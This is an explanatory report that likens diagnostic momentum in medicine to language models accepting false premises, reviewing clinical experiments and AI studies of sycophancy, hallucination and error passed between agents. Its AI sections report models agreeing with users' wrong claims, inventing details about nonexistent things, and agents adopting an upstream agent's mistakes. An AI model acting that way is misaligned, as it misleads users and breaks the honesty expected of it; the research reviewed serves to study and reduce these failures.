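# Diagnostic momentum in medicine as a model for how AI systems accept premises

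## What is diagnostic momentum, and what is its counterpart in AI?

Diagnostic momentum occurs when a diagnosis seems more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next, without new evidence for it. One clinician records a first guess, and clinicians who read the record later treat it as established. The term is used in research on diagnostic error, which examines why doctors sometimes miss diagnoses they know enough to make. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fail in a similar way. When a user, a document or another AI program supplies a false statement, the model may proceed as though it were true.

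### A headache labelled migraine

*Cognitive Errors and Risks Associated with Provider Handoffs* (Frye, Adewale and colleagues, 2018) describes a 23-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with her sixth left-sided headache in two and a half weeks. She also had nausea, vomiting and sensitivity to light. Earlier scans of her head and brain had shown nothing wrong, and a mixture of an anti-nausea drug, an antihistamine and a painkiller had helped each time. She had no history of migraine before the first of these visits, but clinicians labelled her a migraine patient and repeated the treatment whenever she came back.

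On this visit a clinician saw her about two hours before the shift changed. She was alert and scored 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15 (fully awake). The clinician gave her the usual drugs and handed her over as "a migraine, medicated, discharge pending improvement". The next clinician examined her alone, found her drowsy and put the drowsiness down to the medication. Three hours after the dose she was still drowsy and her score had fallen to 10. Her family said she was not herself and was getting her history wrong. The clinician then added bleeding, a mass and infection to the differential diagnosis, the list of possible causes of her signs and symptoms, and ordered an emergency scan. It showed a sinus infection that had broken through the wall of the left eye socket, with signs of meningitis. Surgeons at another hospital operated on her as soon as she arrived. A week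 later she had a stroke, which her doctors attributed to infected, inflamed arteries. She regained her speech and most of her independence.

Someone could have questioned the label well before the scan. At the first visit, the patient's lack of any migraine history was a reason for doubt. Relief after the drugs was weak evidence, because a general painkiller eases many kinds of headache. Each return to the department was a sign that the treatment was not addressing the cause. At the handover (the transfer of a patient, with information and responsibility, between clinicians or teams), the sign-out included a diagnosis and a plan for leaving the department, but no alternative diagnoses or findings that should prompt a rethink. Had both clinicians gone to the bedside together, the first would have seen that the previously alert patient was now drowsy. Frye and colleagues argue that such a joint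 round might have exposed the change earlier. If the drugs had caused the drowsiness, it should also have worn off, but it had not done so after three hours of observation.

The label was defensible, and Frye and colleagues allow that it may have been right at the start. Normal scans are real evidence against a tumour or a bleed on the day of the scan, but much weaker evidence about an infection that has advanced since. Frye and colleagues also wrote knowing the outcome, and they concede that the harm from the delay is hard to measure in this patient. The case illustrates the mechanism, but a single case cannot establish how common it is.

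### Croskerry's definition and the neighbouring errors

Later writers rely on the definition of "diagnosis momentum" in Croskerry (2003), *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them*, which lists some thirty habits of mind that lead doctors into error. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* reproduces the entry, which describes labels that grow "stickier and stickier" once attached to a patient. Patients, paramedics, nurses or physicians may pass the label along. What began as a possibility "gathers increasing momentum until it becomes definite", and people stop considering the other possibilities.

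Several errors on the same list look much like this one. They differ in who makes the error and at what moment.

| Error | Who makes it | When | In the headache case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: giving too much weight to an early piece of information and adjusting too little to what comes later | One clinician | When new findings arrive after a first impression | Blaming the drowsiness on the drugs |
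| Premature closure: accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly and considering the alternatives | One clinician | At the moment of deciding | Sending her home with a migraine, which the second clinician did not do |
| Confirmation bias: looking for support for a diagnosis and not for evidence against it | One clinician | While gathering evidence | Counting relief after a painkiller as proof of migraine |
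| Framing effect: judging a problem differently because of how someone presents it | The receiver, under the influence of the sender's wording | At the moment of telling | Waiting for "improvement" because the sign-out mentioned only that |
| Diagnostic momentum | A chain of people | Across visits and handovers | Treating migraine as settled by the sixth headache |

Frye and colleagues identify anchoring and diagnostic momentum in the case, and they credit the second clinician with avoiding premature closure. The entries for confirmation bias and framing are this report's interpretation of the same facts.

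Diagnostic momentum can build without anyone making a large mistake. One clinician leaves out the word "possible", another copies the shortened entry, and a third reasons soundly from it. In a recent case, doubt disappeared at discharge. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* (Jackson, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who lost strength and feeling in her left leg. Her doctors suspected an autoimmune attack on the network of nerves that serves the leg. They gave her steroids, then five days of antibody infusions and six days of plasma exchange, none of which brought lasting benefit. The team at a specialist hospital came to favour functional neurological disorder, in which the nervous system works abnormally without visible injury. Yet its discharge diagnosis was still the nerve-network one, "suspected plexopathy of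 the lumbosacral plexus", and it mentioned its preferred explanation only in a vague line about "functional symptoms". The rehabilitation team had to work out the functional diagnosis for itself, and learned only by consulting the specialists directly that they had suspected it too.

In that case, the transferring team passed on the word "suspected" with the diagnosis, and the receiving team overturned it. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat momentum mainly as a future danger, if the patient goes to another hospital with "plexopathy" in her record. The ranking of the alternative diagnoses was lost in the transfer, and a receiving team cannot recover it from the name of a diagnosis alone.

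### Models, contexts, agents and handoffs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A language model is an AI model that works on text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its parameters, or weights. These are numbers that ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. The model writes a reply piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it.

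A model's context consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier replies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) notes that an answer to a factual question depends on both the knowledge in the model's parameters and the information in its context. The model is like a locum doctor who has general medical knowledge but knows this patient only through the chart. A sentence in the context has no mark showing whether anyone has checked it, unless the text includes one.

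An AI agent is a model that works on a task with some independence. The Singapore document describes an AI that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents. Delegation produces an agent handoff, in which one agent (the sender) passes a message, summary or result to another (the receiver), which continues the task. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, gives the example of a customer-service system in which a triage agent transfers a customer to a refund agent. By default, the new agent sees the whole previous conversation, but a developer can add a filter that removes part of it, such as the record of every tool the first agent used. The receiver may then get a conclusion without the lookups that produced it, which puts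 it in a similar position to the clinician who took over the headache patient.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of handoff from ordinary communication because it transfers responsibility as well as information. The receiver may check or revise what it receives, or simply build on it.

### Premise acceptance, sycophancy and hallucination

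Premise acceptance occurs when an AI system is given a claim and relies on it without checking whether it is true. A user may put the claim in a question, often as a false presupposition, which is a false claim that the question takes for granted. For example, asking which year a nonexistent treaty was signed presupposes that the treaty exists. The claim may also come from a document, such as a web page, a reference work or the output of a software tool, or from another agent that passes on its conclusion. Clinicians inherit claims in similar ways, from patients, charts and colleagues going off shift.

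Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users to please them. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also counts as sycophantic some replies that merely proceed as if the user's premise were true, so sycophancy overlaps with premise acceptance. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human ratings, and people rate agreement highly. If this were the only reason models accept premises, a false claim should stop influencing them when there is nobody to please.

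Shapira and colleagues tested this on four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a statement endorsing a plausible wrong option, and varied who had supposedly made it. The models followed the false claim even when it came from sources other than the user, and an apparently credible outside source swayed them far more often than the user's own belief did. But an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. In another experiment, the researchers told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that models knowingly give wrong answers to please the user. It does not rule out sycophancy,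 because a habit of pleasing users acquired in training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

Uncertainty may also help explain why models accept premises. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question 50 or 100 times and recorded the share p(a) of runs that ended in each answer a. They used these shares to compute the entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers vary more. They then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. On questions about medical diagnosis, seven models switched to that option in an average of 29.0% of cases where H was zero and 39.6% where it was above zero. Guo and colleagues call the switches at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", but that term implies a motive that Shapira and colleagues' results put in doubt. A model may also switch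 because it gives the new statement too much weight as evidence. "Premise acceptance" is a safer term because it doesn't imply a cause.

Hallucination, in which the model invents a claim itself, often occurs together with accepting a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small language model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions about things that do not exist. In those cases, the model accepted the user's premise that the thing existed and invented details about it. In a chain of agents, one agent can also hallucinate a fact that the next accepts as a premise. A check of the second agent's reasoning might then find nothing wrong except that premise.

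### The comparison as a testable claim

The likeness between the inherited diagnosis and the inherited premise comes down to three statements, each of which could turn out false for clinicians, for AI systems or for both:

1. The inherited claim changes the receiver's conclusion.
2. It does so even when the receiver holds enough evidence to reject it.
3. The claim's apparent certainty grows on the way.

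Testing the first statement requires comparing the same task with and without the claim. Testing the second requires showing that the receiver could have done the task alone, which is easier with a model than with a doctor because a researcher can run a model again with no memory of the earlier attempt. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted a question as solvable only if the receiving agent answered it correctly from its own evidence in at least two of three runs. They then showed the agent a sender's message. In about one in nine solvable cases, the answer changed from right to wrong, which is called an override. Nearly all the overrides they audited reproduced the sender's particular mistake, whereas distraction alone would have produced more varied errors. The first two statements are therefore sometimes true, at least for these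 agents.

The third statement separates momentum from the plain spread of error. Shi and colleagues call the AI version confidence laundering and attribute it to the format of the handoff. An agent may be undecided between two options before it acts, but the next agent receives only the chosen search query or the completed form, which looks the same whether the choice was close or easy. *LProp* (2026) describes the same loss, in which later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise because its uncertainty was not passed on. On this account, certainty appears to grow even if no one overstates anything, because the doubt is left out of the handoff, as it was from the discharge papers of the woman with the weak leg.

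Wording can change as well. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a language model pass texts along chains of 100 steps, with an instruction to share the important parts. In a short news article, hedged phrases were among the first things lost. In a separate set of ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, the tentative texts became more assertive and the most assertive became less so, until all ten settled near 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The third statement therefore holds here for claims that start out tentative, which are the ones that matter for diagnosis. But those claims reached only moderate confidence, well short of the "definite" in Croskerry's definition.

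An inherited view can also lose force, as Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) found directly in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*. They had chains of three agents judge whether Taiwanese officials should lose their seats in recall votes, and showed one-sided public comments to the first agent only. The comments shifted that agent's stance, but by the third agent the shift was 54% smaller. Every agent had the full official evidence, and receivers that disagreed with the view they inherited tended to move back towards their own reading of that evidence. The clinician who took over the headache patient had less to go back to, because the sign-out was one line long and only the departing colleague had seen how alert the patient had been earlier.

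## How far does a handed-over diagnosis sway the next clinician?

Researchers can't test the effect of a wrong handed-over diagnosis on real patients without deliberately misleading their doctors, so they use mannequins and written cases. Their results range from no detectable effect on accuracy to a drop of 65 percentage points.

### A heart attack introduced as a lung clot

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, found the largest effect. Their simulated patient was a mannequin with a pulse, a moving chest and a speaker through which an experienced physician answered questions. The participants were 156 fourth-year medical students in Basel and, in a second round, 44 physicians training in internal or intensive care medicine. Each played the doctor on call in an emergency department and examined the patient with help only from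 a nurse, who followed orders and offered no opinions.

The patient was having a heart attack. When participants asked why he had come, he said that he had chest pain and shortness of breath and that his family doctor had sent him in. The experimenters varied only the family doctor's conclusion, which was a heart attack in one version, a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs) in another, and just a medical emergency in the control version. After that, the patient only answered questions, following a script. If asked about the pain, he said it was pressing and constricting and spread to his left elbow and neck, which is typical of a heart attack. If asked about signs of a clot, he said he had no cough, no pain on breathing, no swollen leg and no recent operation or journey. Participants who were given the wrong diagnosis of embolism could therefore find evidence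 against it by asking.

Participants who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four, to give them time to test it. A senior physician then came in and asked what they thought was wrong with the patient. Meyer and colleagues scored an answer as correct even if it mentioned a heart attack only as one possibility.

Among the students, 48 of 52 (92%) were right when given no prior diagnosis, 49 of 52 (94%) when given the correct one and 14 of 52 (27%) when given the wrong one. Of those given the wrong diagnosis, 31 (60%) repeated it as their own. One comparison in the paper counts 21 students in this group as correct, apparently by including seven who named neither condition, but that is still only 40%.

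The physicians did better. Of the 21 given no prior diagnosis, 20 (95%) were right, compared with 15 of the 23 (65%) given the wrong one. Six of those 23 named embolism (26%, misprinted as 19% in the paper's abstract). The size of the fall in accuracy is much less certain than it was for students. Meyer and colleagues had planned to recruit about 80 physicians but stopped at 44 when a scheduled early analysis showed a clear difference, and trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the effect. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true fall anywhere between less than 10 percentage points and about 50.

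Six of the eight physicians who were misled into a wrong answer had ordered a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), which would probably have corrected them. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity and usually reveals this kind of heart attack. Only 14 of the 38 students who gave a wrong answer had ordered one.

The diagnosis also changed how participants used their time. Students asked a median of seven questions when given no diagnosis or the wrong one, despite the extra minute, and five when given the correct one. Those who heard "embolism" asked a median of one question specific to embolism, and the physicians asked three. The students who avoided the error were more likely to ask what the pain felt like and whether it spread. Meyer and colleagues found that students who had listed these as typical heart attack symptoms in a questionnaire beforehand were no more likely to ask about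 them at the bedside. Students who were misled also had similar knowledge scores and personalities to those who were not.

Tests and treatments followed the diagnosis that participants had heard:

| Action | Students, no diagnosis | Students, wrong diagnosis | Physicians, no diagnosis | Physicians, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-dimer, a blood test for clots | 0% | 42% | 17% | 52% |
| Examining the legs, where clots often start | 0% | 17% | 5% | 35% |
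| Troponin, a blood test for heart damage | 27% | 8% | not reported | not reported |
| Nitroglycerin, a drug for heart pain | 48% | 8% | 76% | 21% |
| Aspirin, an early treatment for heart attack | 17% | 2% | not reported | not reported |

Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that a doctor whose test orders favour the suggested diagnosis shows confirmation bias and not just anchoring, although the two look the same in the final diagnosis. The students' orders fit that description fairly well. But ordering a D-dimer was also a reasonable way to check for embolism, because a low result makes a clot unlikely. The larger fault was that so few students checked for anything else.

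The correct diagnosis could hardly have improved the students' accuracy, since 92% were right without it. It did cut the number of questions they asked, so a prior diagnosis reduced checking even when it was true. (Researchers have since made the same three-way comparison with AI agents, which a later section describes.)

### Six referral letters

In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) expected a similar result but did not find one. They gave 39 medical interns in the Netherlands six cases written as referral letters from a general practitioner. For each intern, two letters stated only the main complaint, two suggested the correct diagnosis and two suggested a plausible wrong one. The interns scored 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0.5 for a partly correct one. Their average score was 0.46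 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in confidence or time taken.

Only the differential diagnosis changed. Interns listed an average of 1.85 alternatives when the letter contained no suggestion, 1.52 when it contained a correct one and 1.42 when it contained a wrong one.

A wrong diagnosis did a lot of damage in Basel but none in this experiment, and this experiment's small sample explains little of the gap. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the true effect of a wrong suggestion was between a loss of 0.10 and a gain of 0.20. The experiment could have missed a modest harm, but it would have detected anything close to the large drop in the students' performance in the simulator.

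Staal and colleagues suggest that the interns' inexperience protected them. On this account, junior doctors have seen too few patients to rely on pattern recognition, so they reason step by step and notice facts that conflict with a suggestion. In the simulator study, however, the students were far easier to mislead than the physicians.

Case difficulty is a more plausible explanation. A wrong suggestion can only lower the accuracy of people who would otherwise have been right, and interns with no suggestion gave a fully correct answer only 47% of the time, compared with 92% for the students in the simulator. One letter described a woman with a twisted ovary. Two of 12 interns recognised it with no suggestion, and two of 15 did so when the letter suggested appendicitis, a more familiar condition that many would probably have guessed anyway. With a correct suggestion, six of 12 recognised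 it. But difficulty cannot explain everything, because a wrong suggestion also had little effect on an easy case. All 12 interns diagnosed heart failure correctly with no suggestion, as did ten of the 11 whose letter suggested pneumonia.

The format may explain that case. The letter gave the reader every relevant finding, whereas the simulated patient revealed a finding only when asked for it. If an inherited diagnosis does harm mainly by narrowing the questions a clinician asks, it will do less harm when the clinician doesn't need to ask any.

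The shorter differential is harder to interpret because of when the researchers collected it. To avoid prompting the interns to reflect while diagnosing, they waited until all six cases were finished, then showed each one again and asked for alternatives. The lists may therefore reflect what interns could think of on a second reading, after they had committed to a diagnosis, rather than what they had considered the first time. Interns who were right listed about as many alternatives as those who were wrong (1.54 and 1.59). A shorter list could still matter later in a real illness, when new symptoms appear and nobody has the right condition in mind, but a single reading of a letter can't test that.

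### Written cases that did mislead

Clinicians can still be swayed by a wrong diagnosis when they read the case in writing. In a later experiment, *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 19 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) as they read 12 cases. Each case ended with a provisional diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, and the residents were asked whether they agreed. They were right in 57% of cases when the provisional diagnosis was correct and in 20% when it was wrong.

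Every case came with a suggested diagnosis, so the gap of 37 percentage points combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the benefit of a right one. But the same comparison in the referral-letter experiment gave a gap of 0.06. The residents were more senior than the interns, and the cases were different. The request to agree or disagree may also have mattered, because it made the colleague's diagnosis the default answer, which the resident needed a reason to reject. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference made one gap larger.

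Residents overturned a wrong suggestion in 22 of 110 readings. Eye tracking showed that in those readings they looked for an average of 6.3 seconds at the findings that pointed to the right diagnosis, compared with about 4 seconds in all the others. Either the extra attention led them to the answer, or they already knew enough to recognise which findings were important. Staal and colleagues think the second is more likely, because studies of X-ray and scan reading show that experts look longer at the relevant areas. The residents were no less confident when they had accepted a wrong suggestion (67% on average) than when they had corrected one (64%).

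A clinician handing over a patient can influence the next clinician even without naming a diagnosis. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) gave 39 emergency physicians one of two descriptions of the same patient with a pulmonary embolism. The first opened with the telltale signs in textbook language, such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The second scattered the same facts through the text in plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". Physicians who read the first version were more likely to include embolism among their three leading diagnoses. A time limit of 62 seconds had no clear effect on this.

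The cases came from an earlier experiment in New Zealand, *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), in which emergency and internal medicine doctors also responded differently to the two versions. Monick and Zhang could not repeat the New Zealand finding for a second disease, which scars the lungs, because only 9% of their physicians thought of it. They suggest that the shift-change handover would be a better place to study framing, since the departing doctor chooses which facts to put first.

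### Heart failure on the triage note

Doctors in an experiment know that the patient isn't real. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for the same effect in the records of 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had a previous diagnosis of congestive heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, and had come in short of breath. Before a doctor saw them, a triage nurse entered a brief reason for the visit. The entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and gave only the symptom in the rest.

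Heart failure and pulmonary embolism both cause breathlessness, so a doctor who settles on the first may overlook the second. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors tested for embolism in 8.8% of visits where the entry mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% where it did not. When the entry mentioned heart failure, doctors also ordered more of the blood tests used to assess it, and any test for embolism came 15.5 minutes later on average (90.4 minutes after arrival instead of 74.9). The analysis compared visits to the same doctor, so the gap does not simply reflect some doctors testing more than others.

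Less testing would be sensible if patients were less likely to have a clot when the nurse's entry mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues checked this by counting the clots that doctors eventually found. During the visit, doctors diagnosed a clot in 0.08% of patients whose entry mentioned heart failure and in 0.23% of the others. Within 30 days, the totals were 1.2% and 1.1%, which was not a significant difference. Ly and colleagues conclude that clots were about equally common in both groups, but that doctors found them later when the entry mentioned heart failure.

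These entries were not randomly assigned, which limits the conclusion. Patients whose entry mentioned heart failure had spent more time in hospital for it, and fewer of them had a previous clot, a recent cancer or a fast heartbeat. The researchers could adjust for these differences, but not for signs missing from their data, such as coughing up blood, or for a nurse's knowledge that a patient often came in with worsening heart failure. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was to blame. The doctor would then still have inherited the diagnosis, but from the patient rather than the note.

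The 30-day comparison is a good but imprecise check. Its margin of error runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer embolisms to 0.36 more, so the patients with heart failure on the note could have had a risk about a fifth lower than the others. That might justify part of the drop of about a third in testing. The count also includes any clot that formed after the visit, for instance during a hospital stay. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they expect this kind of anchoring to explain only a small share of delayed diagnoses.

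### Suggestions from software

Computers now suggest diagnoses too, and the form of the suggestion appears to matter. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether a list of possible diagnoses would make doctors less attached to their first idea. In three online experiments, family physicians in England read a short description of a patient and gave an initial diagnosis. Some then saw a list of diagnoses to consider. All of them then received more information and could change their diagnosis.

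The lists had no consistent effect on whether physicians changed their diagnosis. In the first experiment, they changed it in 50% of cases with a list and 47% without one. In the second, the figures were 15% and 19%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But in the second experiment, physicians who had seen a list rated deliberately uninformative findings as slightly more supportive of their own diagnosis (5.82 out of 10, against 5.46). Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that physicians had found their own diagnosis on the list and taken this as confirmation.

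The third experiment used new physicians and a list without the most likely diagnosis. Of these physicians, 18.9% changed their minds, compared with 9.4% of those whose list had included it. However, 18.0% of physicians with no list had changed theirs. Removing the diagnosis therefore undid a possible harm but added no benefit, though the groups were recruited at different times. The physicians' initial certainty was a much better predictor of a change than the list was. In the second experiment, each extra point of certainty on a ten-point scale lowered the odds of a change by about a third.

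The list may have done so little harm because it gave a dozen possibilities without favouring any of them. In earlier, more realistic experiments, the same research group had found that such lists made doctors more accurate. The results are different when software gives a single answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment,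 the difference was 18.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10.0 to 26.6. The group given flawed recommendations also scored an adjusted 14.0 points lower on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning.

About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the averages cover all six cases, they include three in which the advice was sound, as well as physicians who never looked at it. In that case, the loss among physicians who read a flawed recommendation was probably well above 18 points. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other physicians. The trial used GPT-4o, which is no longer current, but this hardly affects the result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how physicians responded to them.

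*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a larger gap among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the X-rays correctly when the AI rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect, as it had in the simulator, but even experts followed many of the wrong ratings.

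### When the effect is large

Only the simulator trial and the referral-letter experiment compared a wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis. The best available figure for qualified doctors is therefore the fall of 30 percentage points in the simulator trial, which has a wide margin of error. The experiments on residents, radiologists and ChatGPT users compared wrong advice with right advice, so the differences they found are upper estimates of the harm. The observed changes on real wards were smaller. Patients had about a third fewer tests for embolism, and doctors found 1.5 fewer embolisms per thousand patients during the visit.

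A wrong diagnosis seems to do the most damage when the receiver would have been right without it and has to decide which evidence to collect. It also seems to do more damage when it arrives as a single verdict to accept or reject, and when the receiver has little experience. These are hypotheses, because they come from comparing experiments that differ in several ways at once. A more direct test would give the same case to some doctors as a letter and to others as a patient they must question. Martínez and Martínez caution that written cases can make the problem look smaller or larger than it is in practice. Such cases leave out the interruptions and fatigue that make real doctors rely on shortcuts, but also the colleagues and physical examinations that might catch a mistake.

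These studies all cover a single step from one sender to one receiver. They show that an inherited diagnosis can change the conclusion of someone who had the means to reject it. They offer much less support for the idea that certainty grows as a diagnosis is passed on. The interns who read a wrong suggestion rated their confidence at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for those who read none, a difference that chance could easily explain. The closest evidence is the tentative finding that family physicians held on to a diagnosis more firmly after seeing it on a list.

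## Why do trainees and incoming teams accept what they are handed?

A clinician taking over a patient may keep the existing diagnosis because a senior colleague made it, because there is no time to start again, or because the notes leave out the reasons to doubt it. Clinicians could also learn from experience to trust the diagnoses colleagues pass on without checking them, because most are probably right.

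### A run of correct suggestions

*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) tested whether trust builds up in this way. Thirty-eight Dutch residents read eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis above it, and had 75 seconds to read each case and say whether they agreed. Half saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. If correct suggestions built trust, the residents who saw them first should have accepted more of the wrong ones.

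Residents did not accept more wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones. The published scores imply that they accepted 37% after such a run and 46% without one, a difference that chance could explain. (The paper's text gives overall acceptance of wrong suggestions as 52%, but its scores imply about 41%.) By a rough calculation, the results from 19 residents in each group are still compatible with trust raising acceptance by up to seven percentage points. The published procedure also mentions no feedback between cases, so residents would have had to work out the answers themselves to learn that the suggestions were reliable. Working with a dependable colleague for months might build more trust than four cases on paper.

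However, the residents did not need a track record to be swayed. In a pilot test, 15 similar participants diagnosed the same cases without suggestions. They were right 82% of the time on the four cases that later carried a wrong suggestion. In the main experiment, residents rejected the wrong suggestion only 59% of the time, although rejecting a diagnosis should be easier than naming the correct one.

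### Findings that match the label

Examining the patient again is a safeguard only if the second examiner can see what is there, and a suggested diagnosis can change what the examiner sees. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave expert and novice radiologists difficult chest films with invented patient histories. Some histories suggested bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways, and others suggested a healthy patient. The histories affected both the radiologists' diagnoses and the features they reported on the films.

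Vicki LeBlanc's thesis, *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features* (2000), describes similar experiments with photographs of patients and heart tracings. A suggested diagnosis changed which signs people reported and how they read ambiguous ones. The credibility of the suggestion greatly affected the final diagnosis but only slightly affected the signs. When LeBlanc later suggested a competing diagnosis, participants did not reinterpret what they had seen. In a related experiment, LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues told students that a tracing showed one of three named conditions, hoping to draw attention to the alternatives. The suggestion influenced the reported features as much as before. A finding recorded under a wrong diagnosis may therefore persist after someone questions the diagnosis, and then be treated as evidence for it.

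*The biasing effect of clinical history on physical examination diagnostic accuracy* (2011) complicates this account. Sibbald and Cavalcanti gave 180 residents a short patient history and asked them to examine a heart simulator. When the physical findings fitted the diagnosis that the history suggested, 75% of residents diagnosed the patient correctly. When the simulator had a different condition, 31% succeeded if it produced unexpected findings and only 2% if it merely lacked the expected ones. Yet residents in all three groups identified findings about equally well. Most of those with a misleading history gave up their first idea but still failed to reach the right diagnosis. Some of the gap may exist because the other conditions were harder to diagnose, but the result suggests that doubting a handed-over diagnosis is not enough to find the correct one.

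Trainees can also report findings selectively. Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2011) asked 38 residents to judge suggested diagnoses and then list what they would tell a supervisor about each patient. The residents mentioned 39% of the findings that supported the suggested diagnosis and 25% of those that supported the alternative. This imbalance did not depend on whether they had accepted the suggestion. A supervisor who relies on such a summary is less likely to notice if the suggested diagnosis is wrong.

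### Rank

Trainees seldom contradict their seniors openly. For *Focused Ethnography of Diagnosis in Academic Medical Centers* (2018), Chopra, Harrod and colleagues followed four hospital teaching teams for 168 hours and rarely saw anyone disagree with the attending, the senior physician in charge. "It's hard to argue with them," one resident said, and colleagues rarely joined in when someone did object. An intern said they would push back over serious harm to a patient, but that this didn't happen much. The researchers did not record diagnostic errors, so they could not say how often staying silent contributed to one.

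In the simulation study *Facing hierarchy*, eight obstetrics residents worked with a supervisor whose scripted decision endangered a mother and her baby. Some residents only reported clinical information, and others arranged the facts to steer the supervisor towards a different decision. Juniors also hint for reasons other than fear of the supervisor. In a 2024 simulation, *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, junior team members also avoided open challenges, and the reason they gave most often was that the patient could hear them.

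Specialists defer to earlier diagnoses even when no supervisor is present, so rank cannot fully explain the deference. In a trial by Joann Elmore and colleagues, described by Healio (2022), 149 pathologists diagnosed skin biopsies from 90 patients. More than a year later they received the same images again, this time with a diagnosis from another experienced pathologist, and their answers moved towards that diagnosis. *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that they moved towards both more severe and milder diagnoses, and sometimes from a correct answer to a wrong one. Pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all shifted in much the same way, apparently without noticing, so they could not have chosen to stop.

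### Copied examinations

An incoming team learns much of what it knows from the medical record, where a copied examination can look like a new one. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analysed notes from an American intensive care unit and found that copied text made up 42% of residents' notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022. In a manual check of 173 notes from 2022, 76% had copied text in the physical examination, and in 10% the examination came entirely from another author. A doctor who reads the same heart and lung findings on three successive days may assume that three people listened to the chest.

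The copied text contained at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note included "No new imaging," copied from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-rays. But most of the errors were omissions, such as a drug missing from the plan. Outdated statements were the only type of error that was more common in notes with more copying. A single reviewer checked the notes, and the study did not examine whether any of the errors affected a diagnosis.

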